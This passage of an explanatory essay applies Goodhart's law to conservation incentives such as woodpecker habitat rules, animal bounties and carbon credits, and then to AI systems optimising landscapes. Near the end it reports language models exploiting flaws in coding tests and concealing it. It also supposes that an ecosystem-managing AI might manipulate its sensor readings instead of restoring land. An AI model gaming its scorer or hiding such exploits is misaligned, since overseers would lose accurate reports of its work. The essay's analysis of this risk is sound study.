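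Lueck and Michael estimate that the extra felling in the Sandhills removed enough habitat for 21 to 67 colonies, assuming ideal conditions. Private land there had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s, so the loss could have been substantial. But the result for colonies within 5 miles was not statistically significant, perhaps because some of those plots were already under restriction. They also couldn't estimate how much habitat the Act had saved by stopping owners who already had woodpeckers from felling. Their study therefore shows that the Act caused some habitat loss, but not that the species would have done better without the Act.

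Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* used different data and also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to fell trees, and to clear-cut when they did. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found this response among timber companies but not among other private owners. But small owners can react too. After the US Fish and Wildlife Service published a map of woodpecker clusters in 2006, the city of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, issued 368 logging permits in eight months but few building permits, according to Adler's *Anti-Conservation Incentives*.

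Adler, a legal scholar, suggests that the Act's net effect on private land could be negative. The studies he cites are good evidence that the incentive exists but, for the reason Lueck and Michael give, they don't show whether the net effect is negative.

### Advance notice and hidden animals

John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood (2006) studied land near Tucson, Arizona, where the government had proposed critical habitat for the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl. By Adler's account, owners developed the designated land about a year earlier, on average, than equivalent land outside it. The government had listed the owl and published the proposed boundaries months before any restrictions took effect, which gave owners time to act. The price of undeveloped land inside the boundaries also fell relative to other land, consistent with buyers fearing restrictions.

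Building a house a year early doesn't necessarily destroy more habitat in the end, but it removes a year in which somebody might have protected the land. Tucson may also be unusual, since critical habitat designation has had no consistent effect on land prices across the country. But landowners elsewhere have also rushed to act before a rule took effect. Lueck and Michael report that when North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months.

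Owners can also hide a species by keeping biologists out. After the Preble's meadow jumping mouse was listed, researchers surveyed landowners in its range in Colorado and Wyoming. Adler reports that some owners had improved habitat for the mouse while others had made their land less suitable, and the researchers concluded that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Many owners also refused to allow surveys for the mouse, so a low count could mean either that mice were scarce or that few owners had let anyone look.

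### Listing with and without money

*The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina, 2006), a working paper published in a journal the following year, compared 135 listed vertebrate species with 295 endangered but unlisted ones nationwide. It matched each listed species with the four unlisted ones most similar in type of animal, initial risk, scientific interest and the politics of the states where they lived. It then compared how their risk scores, which run from 0 (extinct) to 5 (safest), changed between 1993 and 2004.

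| Group | Species | Effect on risk score |
|---|---|---|
| All listed species | 135 | −0.02, not distinguishable from zero |
| Listed, with substantial funding | 34 | +0.41 |
| Listed, with little or no funding | 101 | −0.18 |

The funded group is the top quarter of recipients, which received 95 percent of the money spent on the sample. Ferraro and his co-authors suggest that listing a species without funding it encourages landowners to get rid of the species or its habitat, and that funding pays for enough monitoring to prevent this. But they had no data on what landowners did.

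Agencies may also have spent their money on the species most likely to recover. Funded species would then look better than average, and the rest worse, even if listing had no effect. Ferraro and his co-authors reply that much of the money went to species in conflict with development, which seem less likely to recover. Their negative result for unfunded species would lose statistical significance if an unmeasured factor had doubled a declining species' odds of being listed. The positive result for funded species would withstand a much stronger hidden factor, but it disappeared when they used a different measure of recovery. The study is therefore weaker evidence of pre-emptive habitat destruction than the work on woodpeckers.

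### Safe harbor agreements

The Fish and Wildlife Service introduced safe harbor agreements for the woodpecker in 1995. An owner agrees to maintain habitat for the birds already on the land, which serve as the baseline, and the government promises not to impose further restrictions if more arrive. An owner who starts with two colonies and attracts three more can later fell trees as long as habitat for two remains. Because new birds no longer bring an expected loss, the owner has no reason to keep them away.

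Lueck and Michael (2004) found that owners near woodpeckers felled timber prematurely in the 1980s, but found little evidence of this in the 1990s. Safe harbor may help explain the difference, but it began only halfway through the decade, and in 1992 the Service had already drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each colony. The study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

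The woodpecker's recovery doesn't settle the question either. The Service moved the bird from endangered to the less severe category of threatened in 2024, but most of the colonies are on public land, where managers burn the undergrowth and install artificial nest holes. The owners who sign agreements may also be mainly those who already intended to keep their old pines, like the forest owners who joined California's carbon program without changing their plans.

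In the commentary *Perverse Incentives and the Endangered Species Act*, Adler (2008) argued that safe harbor agreements do little to prevent pre-emptive clearing and favoured paying owners for habitat instead. Unlike safe harbor, payment gives owners a reason to attract a species as well as removing the reason to avoid it. But it costs public money, some of which would go to owners who would have kept the habitat anyway.

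### The 2026 change to the law

The incentive to clear land early came largely from the legal definition of "harm". The Act forbids people to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming it. From 1975, federal regulations defined harm to include habitat damage that injures or kills wildlife, and the Supreme Court upheld a later version of that definition in 1995.

In July 2026 the government rescinded the definition. The agencies now accept the 1995 dissent's argument that "take" covers only acts aimed at particular animals (Federal Register, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act*, 2026). They rely on a 2024 ruling that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Department of the Interior (2026) said the change would reduce burdens on landowners. The rule was due to take effect on 14 September 2026, but opponents had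 filed three lawsuits by mid-July (National Law Review, *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act*, 2026). Federal agencies must still avoid jeopardising listed species or destroying their critical habitat.

If the rule survives, an owner without woodpeckers has much less reason to fell early, because the birds' arrival would no longer restrict felling in the same way. But an owner who already has them may be able to fell the trees around them. Whether woodpeckers gain or lose depends on whether owners cleared more habitat to avoid the restrictions than the restrictions made them keep, and Lueck and Michael couldn't compare the two. Safe harbor agreements also become less attractive, since owners have less need for protection from restrictions.

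The lawsuits create another problem, because an owner who thinks a court or a later government may restore the old definition has a reason to fell trees while the new rule is in force. A temporary relaxation could therefore cause more clearing than a permanent one or none at all.

### Rats in Hanoi

The best-documented story of people breeding animals for a bounty comes from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread plague. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed it from colonial archives and recounts it in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini. He first found a file of about a hundred forms, dated April to July 1902, that listed the rats killed each day. The daily count rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days. It peaked at 20,112 on 21 June, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*.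 The count later fell to zero, and nothing in the file explained why.

Further research supplied an explanation. Sewer workers had gone on strike rather than hunt rats, and the city had offered the public a few cents for each tail handed in at a police station. After about three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Others were smuggling rats in from the surrounding region. Breeding pays if

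bounty > cost of raising the animal + expected penalty for fraud

and a rat that feeds itself in a sewer costs almost nothing to raise.

Nobody knows how many of the tails came from farmed or smuggled rats. The forms also don't record how many rats remained in the city, so the campaign is better evidence that the tail count became meaningless than that the bounty increased the rat population.

### Pigs, hawks and cobras

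In 2007 and 2008, Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, paid hunters $40 for each feral pig's tail. Researchers from Auburn University estimated the number of pigs and found that it grew during the program. There were reports of hunters buying tails from meat processors, but the researchers put more weight on how people hunted. Hunters put out bait, which helped sows raise more young, and they preferred to shoot large males, whose loss barely slows breeding. Pig numbers might have risen without the bounty too, but the case shows how a bounty can fail even if hunters kill a pig for every tail they turn in.

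A bounty can also reduce the number of animals and still harm the people it is meant to help. In 1885 Pennsylvania began paying 50 cents for each dead hawk, owl, weasel or mink, to protect farmers' poultry. C. Hart Merriam, who ran the federal government's research on birds and mammals, calculated that the state had spent about $90,000 in 18 months to save $1,875 worth of chickens. He estimated that farmers had lost nearly $3.9 million to mice that the dead predators would have eaten. That figure is doubtful because it assumes that each of the 128,571 animals killed would have prevented $30 of damage. Even without that loss, the bounty cost 48 times the value of the poultry it saved. Pennsylvania repealed the law in 1887.

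The Delhi cobra bounty is the most famous example, but it has the weakest evidence. In the usual story, British officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their snakes when the officials cancelled the bounty. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised the story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. Retellings such as Everything Everywhere's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre of 1902* present it as fact, but they rarely give a date or an official's name, or cite a document from the time. Colonial governments in India did pay for dead snakes, so the story is plausible, but without better evidence it should count as an illustration rather than a documented case.

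### Payments that worked

Since 2002, Louisiana has paid hunters for the tails of nutria, a large South American rodent that eats marsh plants. In state aerial surveys, the area of damaged marsh fell from about 80,000 acres when the program began to less than 20,000 a decade later, though storms and drought may have contributed. Hunters have to register, get the landowner's permission and record where they hunted. The bounty of $4 to $6 a tail is probably too low to make raising nutria in captivity profitable. Most importantly, the state surveys the marsh as well as counting tails, so fraudulent tails would not make the marsh look healthier.

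Payment per tail is less suitable for eradication, because the last animals take the longest to find and earn hunters no more than the first. When Britain set out to remove the same species, known there as the coypu, from eastern England in 1981, it paid trappers a salary instead. This gave them a reason not to finish, since success would end their jobs. The government therefore promised them a bonus of up to three times their annual salary for complete eradication, with the amount shrinking if the work took too long. It declared success in 1989.

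## Which mechanism explains which failure

People in Hanoi raised rats for their tails, a clear case of adversarial failure. Most other cases are harder to label, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four mechanisms often occur together. A label means little unless evidence could show it to be wrong, so the table lists evidence that would count against each label.

| Proxy | Omitted part of the goal | Mechanism | Evidence that would refute the assignment |
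|---|---|---|---|
| Hectares under restoration | Lasting carbon, native species | Causal; also adversarial where owners collect a subsidy | Plantations averaging as much carbon and as many native species as regrowing forest |
| Total forest area | Whether the forest is natural | Causal | Natural forest expanding wherever total forest does |
| Hectares of trees planted on savanna | Grassland species, the land's history | Wrong map, then extremal | Pollen or soil carbon showing that the planted land used to be forest |
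| Carbon above a regional average | What the owner would have done anyway | Regressional and adversarial | Owners joining no more often where the average is too low |
| Buffer pool balance | Future fires | Mostly a poor forecast; perhaps adversarial | Contribution rates that would have covered losses on typical forest land |
| Protected hectares | Clearing that protection prevents | Causal | New parks preventing as much clearing per hectare as parks on threatened land |
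| Averted-loss offsets | The real risk to the protected habitat | Adversarial | Similar unprotected sites losing habitat as fast as regulators assumed |
| Wetland credits | Flood protection near towns | Adversarial | New wetlands protecting as many buildings as the old ones did |
| Number of species | Which species they are | Causal | Native species increasing in stocked lakes |
| Red List Index | Extinctions, declines within a category | Adversarial (a prediction) | No change in spending or reclassification since the index became a target |
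| Cats removed from an island | Rabbits that the cats had eaten | Causal | Rabbits increasing as much on a similar island that kept its cats |
| Young salmon released | A wild run that sustains itself | Causal | Runs staying large after releases stop |
| Panda numbers | Predators that need more space | Causal | Leopards recovering along with pandas |
| Woodpeckers on private land | Habitat the birds haven't reached yet | Adversarial | Owners far from any colony felling just as early |
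| Tails handed in | Animals still alive | Adversarial | Surveys showing fewer animals as the tail count rose |

The strength of the evidence for these labels varies. The woodpecker label has good support, because researchers compared landowners near many colonies with landowners near few. The label for Macquarie Island's cats is weaker, because the rabbit virus failed at almost the same time as the cats were removed. The label for the Red List Index is based on a prediction by Newton that nobody seems to have tested.

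### Adverse selection: regressional or adversarial?

Part of California's over-crediting comes from using one regional average for both wetter and drier forests, an error that no owner caused. Even if the state had required every owner to enrol, those in wetter areas would have earned credits for ordinary forest, and owners below the average would have paid nothing to offset those credits. This part of the over-crediting is regressional, because paying owners for high scores also pays them for the error in those scores.

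Part of the failure is adversarial, because owners choose whether to join and where to draw the boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a non-causal cobra effect, because the payment gives owners a reason to seek high scores, which they get without changing the land.

Researchers could separate the two causes of excess credits by applying the credit rule to a random sample of private forests. Excess credits in that sample would be regressional, and any higher rate among real projects would come from owners' choices.

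The distinction affects the remedy. Demski and Garrabrant think regressional failure is the easiest to correct, because a manager can use Bayes' rule to discount each score by the part that is probably error. But this assumes that discounting the scores doesn't change which options are available. In the first section it did, because the owners of the better marshes refused to sell them at the discounted price.

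### Savanna planting: a Goodhart failure or a wrong map?

The map of potential tree cover, which left out fire and grazing, would have misjudged savannas even if nobody had wanted to plant trees. In *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes three ways to be wrong about a relationship: people may learn it incorrectly, it may stop holding before they act, or their action may break it. The tree map is an example of the first.

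Large pledges can turn that error into a Goodhart failure. Suppose a country has 2 million hectares of cleared forest. It can meet a pledge of 1 million hectares by planting only on that land, but to meet a pledge of 5 million, it must plant at least 3 million hectares of savanna or other land that wasn't cleared of forest. Planting serves the goal up to 2 million hectares and may work against it beyond that. This change of regime defines one kind of extremal failure. If savanna made up the same share of planting under small and large pledges, the map alone would be the better explanation.

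Mateusz argues that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causes, which would mean that every one involves a wrong map. By that standard, even the windmill builder whose wind map was accurate until the windmills slowed the wind had left out their effect. This may be right in principle, but the two errors call for different checks. Ecologists can test the soil for signs of an old savanna before anyone plants, whereas the builder has to predict how the windmills will change the wind.

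### The buffer pool: a failed proxy or a poor forecast?

California's wildfire reserve failed mainly because of poor forecasting. The contribution rates were too low for the fires that came, and would have been even if nobody had cared about the pool's balance. The extremal mechanism doesn't fit well either, because forest conditions moved outside their historical range as the climate warmed, not because anyone pursued a high balance.

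Goodhart's law may explain part of the shortfall if flat contribution rates attracted owners of fire-prone land. Researchers could estimate how much by recalculating the losses as if the projects were spread evenly over all eligible forest. Any remaining shortfall would be due to forecasting error.

### Failures that the law does not explain

Some failures come from a lack of staff or enforcement and would have happened even without a metric. A marine reserve without staff protects few fish, whether or not it counts toward a 30 percent target, and measuring its protection more accurately wouldn't add rangers. When English housebuilders left out required ecological features, the plans may have been good, but nobody made the builders follow them.

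A proxy also can't settle a disagreement about the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that Goodhart's law assumes a coherent goal that people understand. If committee members want incompatible things, there may be no measure that tracks what all of them want. Halving the anchovy catch leaves more food for seabirds and less for people, and a better count of anchovy won't settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise, and warns that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

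The goal may also be too vague to measure. *On the normative roles of biodiversity and naturalness in conservation* argues that if biodiversity itself were the goal, people should maximise it by building new ecosystems full of non-native species and genetically modified organisms. Few conservationists want that, so they need to say which species and conditions they do want before anyone can judge a proxy.

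### Weak and strong failure

Identifying the mechanism doesn't show how much damage a failure does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) separates weak failure, in which further optimisation is useless, from strong failure, in which it does harm. It uses the same model as the marsh survey in the first section, where a score is the goal plus an error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine the correlation between score and goal among the options that remain as a manager becomes more selective. The failure is weak if this correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative.

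The result depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, stricter selection keeps improving the true outcome, although the correlation between the proxy and the goal slowly weakens. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which very large errors are more common, the improvement can stop. Suppose the true worth of marshes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the survey adds an exponential error that averages 0.1. Once the trust's cutoff is high enough, raising it further leaves the average true worth of the selected marshes at about 0.9.

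Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical example, errors that exceed any large value x have a mean of 4x/3, and the trust considers only marshes that score at least 10.

| True worth of the marsh | Smallest error that qualifies | Average error if it qualifies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 13 |

The poorer marsh needs a larger error to qualify, and larger errors exceed the cutoff by more, so on average it ranks above the better one. If a site's worth has an upper limit and the error is independent of it, extremely strict selection eventually does no better than choosing at random. As a rough guide to such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a proxy with a 0.99 correlation with the goal can become counterproductive once a manager selects fewer than the top 14 percent of sites, and that selecting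 the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The danger is much smaller when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, for example when a few sites really are worth far more than the rest.

In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi redefined the outcomes by what happens to the goal. Failure is benign if the proxy becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The bell-curve case is therefore benign when the goal varies more than the error. The case of the marshes with heavy-tailed errors changes from a strong failure under the 2024 definition to a weak one, because the marshes' average worth falls back only to what random choice would give.

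The 2025 paper also lets the error depend on the goal, which the earlier paper did only for a worst case. In the 2025 paper's main example, the worst options tend to have the largest errors, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the damage doesn't depend only on whether the tail is heavy. This is a single constructed example, and no one in it games the score.

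Ecologists rarely have enough data to measure the tail of an error distribution. The California case provides limited evidence: a single New Mexico forest supplied a disproportionate share of the excess credits, and its very large error came with little or no estimated benefit. In most of the other cases, people changed the land rather than choosing among fixed options, so the theorems don't apply directly. We can still check whether pushing the proxy further left the goal worse off.

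By that test, planting trees on dry savanna and stocking lakes with introduced fish look strong. Remote parks look weak, because the extra hectares waste money but don't cause any clearing. Chile's planting subsidy looks weak for carbon, since it had no detectable effect there, but it appears to have slightly harmed native species. The woodpecker rules could be either, because nobody knows whether they destroyed more habitat than they saved.

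Credits and offsets can turn a weak failure into a strong one, because even a worthless one permits an emission or some clearing elsewhere.

### Remedies and their costs

More careful surveys reduce regressional error but require more fieldwork. Measuring several parts of the goal helps with causal failure. Manheim observes that if a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, every other subject has zero weight, so adding even a crude measure of the others reduces the distortion. *Natural capital approaches for the optimal design of policies for nature recovery* applies the same idea to British land use. It notes that paying for ecosystem services doesn't guarantee more wildlife, and simulates adding separate prices for eight groups of species.

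Extra measures add complexity, and someone has to work out how people could game each one. They also give little protection if they share a weakness, such as the same inflated baseline. Combining them into one index can also hide failures. *Towards positive net outcomes for biodiversity*, which developed an index for Dutch dairy farming, warns that excellent results on six indicators could mask an unacceptable result on a seventh, and therefore adds minimum safeguards alongside the index.

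The remedy for extremal failure is to limit how far anyone pushes the proxy. An agency could reward dead wood only up to the highest volume that ecologists have studied. The drawback is that people become complacent once they reach the limit. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim 2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of emissions credits that countries could transfer from places that had exceeded their goal to places that had missed it. Once countries had met the targets, nobody had a reason to attempt anything more ambitious.

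Adversarial failure is harder to prevent because people adapt to the rule. Manheim discusses three ways to make a rule harder to exploit:

- **Randomisation.** If inspectors visited on a random date, the farmer who floods a field for one day in April would have to keep it wet for longer. But people may think it unfair if rewards depend partly on luck, and the weaker link between effort and reward can discourage them.
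- **Secrecy.** People can't easily game a measure they don't know about. Secrecy wears off as they see who gets rewarded, and it makes outside checks difficult. It also fails if officials whose own performance depends on the results leak the details.
- **Judgement after the event.** Tracking similar forests outside California's program, as Coffield and colleagues suggest, would set each baseline in this way. Owners would wait longer for their money, and whoever chose the comparison forests would have a new opportunity for favouritism. Publishing the method in advance and having an independent body apply it would reduce that risk.

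The Red List Index for plants relies on a sample of several thousand species. *Green Plants in the Red* acknowledges that conservationists could raise the index by helping only those species, but suggests that the sample's size and variety reduce this risk. Keeping the sample secret might reduce it further, but would prevent outsiders from checking the assessments.

### Overlap and hindsight

The mechanisms overlap, since an adversarial failure can also fit another label, as California's credits do. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* adds that it is hard to show that the four mechanisms cover every failure, because the taxonomy mixes statistical definitions with one based on who is acting.

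Even the definitions vary. Mateusz uses "regressional" for an action that raises the measure both directly and through the goal. A lake owner might clean the water, which helps native fish return, and also stock new species. That would fit Mateusz's definition, but Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call the stocking causal.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because anyone who knows how a case ended can find a mechanism to fit it. The evidence in the last column of the table helps only if somebody collects it. In a fairer test, several people would label new schemes independently before the results were known, then compare their labels with each other and with the results.

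The categories can still help people choose a remedy, even when a case fits more than one. For example, an official who sees only regressional error in California's credits will pay for better forest maps, while an official who also sees adversarial failure will first ask how developers might use the maps.

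## What an AI system optimising an ecosystem would inherit

A government that put an AI system in charge of a landscape would have to give it a number to maximise. Nobody has a formula for a healthy wetland, so that number would be a proxy. The system would learn to recognise forests and farms from maps that people had labelled, and it would learn the mistakes in those maps too. It would measure its gains against an assumed baseline. Once its decisions affected where money went, landowners would adapt to them.

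An AI system might avoid some human failures because it has no reputation to protect and can compare more sites than a planning office can. But searching harder for a high score doesn't correct errors in the objective, labels or baseline, and it can increase their effect.

### The omitted-attributes theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an objective that covers only part of what people want does harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, such as stored carbon, native birds and clean water. More of any attribute is better, but each requires limited resources, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The AI system is given a fixed proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

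Their first theorem is that if such a system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. Suppose one of them, say the number of native birds, were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free resources without lowering the score, and spending those resources on carbon would raise the score, so the system would not have reached its highest-scoring state.

That outcome need not be bad, since people may care little about what the proxy leaves out. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is bad. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any given level of value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set.) If this holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy ends at or below any given level of value, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

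Suppose a manager divides 100 units of resource among carbon and three attributes that nobody measures: native species, flood protection and clean water. The goal is to maximise the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts, so an extra unit is worth more where an attribute is scarce. The system's score counts only carbon, and the other three can't fall below 0.1 units.

| Carbon | Each of the other three | Goal |
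|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.7 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.9 |
| 70 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 97 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.7 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

If the system starts with carbon at 5, raising carbon raises the goal score until the split is equal. Anyone who evaluated the system at that point would think carbon was a good proxy. After that, more carbon lowers the goal score, slightly at first. The last step in the table adds less than 3 percent to the carbon score but lowers the goal score more than any earlier step.

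### Where the theorem is too weak or too strong

The result depends heavily on the proviso about lower bounds. Suppose the land is an abandoned mine with 2 units of each attribute, worth 2.8 in total, and the three unmeasured attributes can't fall below 1. Maximising carbon halves those three attributes but raises the total value to 4.6, so the land is still better than it was.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on the model, Neth makes this objection with a similar example. The theorem shows that optimisation would be very harmful if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be. Neth also thinks the compactness condition is too strict, because it excludes any goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

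He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. At least one omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. If both hold, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. An old rainforest probably meets this condition, if no amount of carbon would make up for losing its native species, but the abandoned mine probably doesn't.

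Both versions assume that the system can shift resources freely between attributes and that it continues until it cannot raise its score any further. Neither includes an estimate of how long this takes. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the published summary of the paper's peer review, records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. On abandoned pasture, for instance, regrowing natural forest increases both carbon and native species. The theorem becomes relevant once adding carbon means losing something else, as when a manager replaces mixed forest with a faster-growing plantation.

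### CAPTAIN

In 2022, Daniele Silvestro and three co-authors introduced CAPTAIN, a program that learns where to place nature reserves. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. CAPTAIN's original training method runs many slightly altered copies of the program through whole simulations, then adjusts the program toward the copies that received the highest rewards. The original reward combined changes in species' extinction risk with a penalty for cost.

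*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPTAIN as the first framework to treat conservation planning as a sequence of such decisions. It reports that CAPTAIN substantially outperformed Marxan, a standard planning program that computes one plan from a snapshot of the data. This is partly the developers' assessment, since Silvestro helped develop CAPTAIN.

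A newer version plans restoration. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, tested it on 100 simulated landscapes, each with 500 plant species. For every grid square, a small neural network takes in 16 figures, including cost, human disturbance, threatened species and the carbon the square could regain. It ranks the squares, and the program restores the top 100 at each of 30 steps, which covers about 30 percent of the land. The reward is

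reward = a × carbon + b × biodiversity + c × budget

where a, b and c are weights that the researchers choose. They kept the budget weight at 0.5 and varied the other two.

| Carbon weight | Biodiversity weight | Average carbon gain | Species whose extinction risk fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 24% | 30% |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.1 | in between | 71–76% |
| 0 | 0.5 | just over 11% | 71–76% |

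The number of threatened species fell by about 25 percent when the reward left out biodiversity and by 62 to 69 percent when the reward included it. A biodiversity weight only one quarter the size of the carbon weight was enough to produce most of the improvement.

The carbon-only version did not drive biodiversity to its minimum, although the first theorem might suggest it would, because the program can only remove human disturbance from a square. It can't plant eucalyptus or drain a marsh. Leaving biodiversity out of the reward therefore deprived species of a benefit without making most of them worse off. A system that could also choose what to plant would not have this protection.

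The biodiversity results may be overstated because the program is tested on a measure similar to the one it was trained on. The reward counts the share of each species' population that lives in restored squares and gives threatened species more weight. The simulation moves a species to a safer category as restored squares cover more of its natural range. A program trained on one of these measures should do well on the other, even if neither predicts extinction very accurately.

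The part of the score based on population share can also rise when a species declines. If a species has 1,000 plants, 300 of them in restored squares, its share is 0.3. If 500 of the plants outside those squares die, the share doubles to 0.6, even though the species has lost half its population. CAPTAIN has no action that would kill those plants, but this flaw would matter in a system with a wider choice of actions.

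CAPTAIN recommends areas to protect but does not implement the protection. Quintero Ossa and colleagues say that tools of this kind should inform human decision-makers, because establishing the recommended protected areas involves legal and political steps that the model leaves out. They applied a related version to 583 species in New Zealand waters. It projected 5 or 6 critically endangered species with protection, compared with 60 without. However, these are the simulation's own risk categories, and each result comes from a single training run.

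In other research systems, too, the choice of objective determines much of the outcome in advance. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs learn to manage sea otters and northern abalone, both at risk of extinction, by maximising the sum of the two populations. Otters eat abalone, and a gain in otters can offset a loss of abalone in the sum, so the researchers steer the trained programs toward a balance. The simulated ranger patrols in *VORTEX* (2025) start from a basic reward of 0.9 for each secure area and 0.1 for each area at risk. Like a target for protected hectares, this reward ignores how many animals an area has. VORTEX then uses a language model to adjust the reward to people's preferences, which could correct the problem if somebody mentions the animals.

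*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) openly treats the weights as a way to encode policy. That seems right, and it means a dispute over how much wetland a hectare of crops is worth will become a dispute over a coefficient.

### Inherited labels

Silvestro and colleagues also ran CAPTAIN on data from South America's Atlantic Forest. They gave each type of land a fixed disturbance score: 0 for forest and natural grassland, 0.3 for secondary forest, 0.5 for plantation, 0.7 for farmland and 1 for cities. A square that is half plantation and half farmland scores 0.6. If the map had labelled the plantation as forest, the square would score 0.35, and the program would calculate a smaller gain from restoring it.

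India's official forest maps classify shade coffee as forest, so a model trained on them to recognise forest in satellite images would learn to do the same. The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because researchers check the model against a held-back part of the same map, where shade coffee is also labelled as forest.

Missing labels cause a similar problem. Many Atlantic Forest species have no assessed extinction risk, so Silvestro and colleagues drew categories for them at random, in the proportions found among assessed species. They repeated the planning 30 times with new draws and favoured the squares that the program chose most often. Repeating the draws reduces the effect of random error, but if unassessed species tend to be rarer than assessed ones, all 30 runs understate their risk.

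### Inherited baselines, and people who respond

CAPTAIN's carbon reward tracks changes in

(carbon now − carbon at the start) / (natural carbon − carbon at the start)

where natural carbon is what the land would hold without human disturbance. In a simulation the researchers know this figure, but on real land somebody has to estimate it. An estimate based on the map of potential tree cover that left out fire and grazing would make old savanna look like land with carbon to regain. The Atlantic Forest study partly guards against this by giving grassland the same disturbance score as forest.

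The formula also compares the present with the start of the program, rather than with what would have happened without it. This does no harm in the simulations, because the researchers let each landscape settle before the program began, so little would have regrown anyway. On real land, abandoned pasture often regrows without help, so a system rewarded by this formula could earn credit for choosing pasture that was already turning into forest.

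Landowners don't respond to the program in these simulations, so costs and disturbance don't depend on which squares it chooses. If an agency published such a map and used it to buy land or restrict its use, owners in high-priority squares could raise their prices, or clear the land first, as some owners of woodpecker habitat did. How strongly owners would react to an AI system's map is conjecture, but there is no obvious reason they would react less than they do to a ministry's.

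Payments would strengthen the reaction. Silvestro and colleagues propose selling biodiversity credits alongside carbon credits. In their simulations, a species earns one credit when it moves from a threatened category to a non-threatened one. They chose this measure as a simple example and say that others would work too. Under it, moving a species from Vulnerable to Near Threatened earns a credit, but moving one from Critically Endangered to Endangered earns nothing. This would give project developers the same reason Newton saw in the Red List Index to concentrate on species near the boundary.

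### Optimising a learned score

Instead of writing a formula, people could train a model on their judgements, for example by having ecologists compare pairs of restored sites, and then optimise whatever the model predicts they would prefer. AI developers already do this with language models, and call the predictor a reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises such a predictor too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using its comparisons of pairs of answers. When they optimised a language model's answers against one of the small models, that model's score kept rising, but the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

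In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true gain then followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has all gone. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it held when they went up to 60,000. More training data and larger reward models generally gave better results but did not remove the decline. They point out that simple regressional error, with bell-shaped noise, can't explain a decline, so some other mechanism must have been at work.

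Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Neth cites later work in which combining several reward models reduced the problem. Neth also cites evidence from 2025 that language models exploit flaws in coding and problem-solving tests and conceal that they have done so. Exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

Reward hacking also makes an AI system's abilities harder to measure. If a model passes some tests by cheating, its score depends on whether the evaluators count those passes as successes or failures. An agency that saw only the higher score could badly misjudge what the system can do.

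Whether a system managing a wetland would behave this way is conjecture. A computer task often has an automatic scorer that returns a result within hours, so a model has many chances to find a flaw in the scorer. A wetland responds over years, so the system would have fewer chances. But it would see only readings from sensors, image classifiers and databases. If it could influence those sources, raising the readings might be easier than restoring the wetland.

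### What wider monitoring would leave

The obvious response to the theorem is to measure more, so that the objective leaves out less. This is becoming easier. Sutherland and colleagues report that BirdNET, a program that identifies birds by sound, could recognise almost a thousand species in 2021 and three times as many by 2025. The largest global database of species records grows by more than 420 million records a year.

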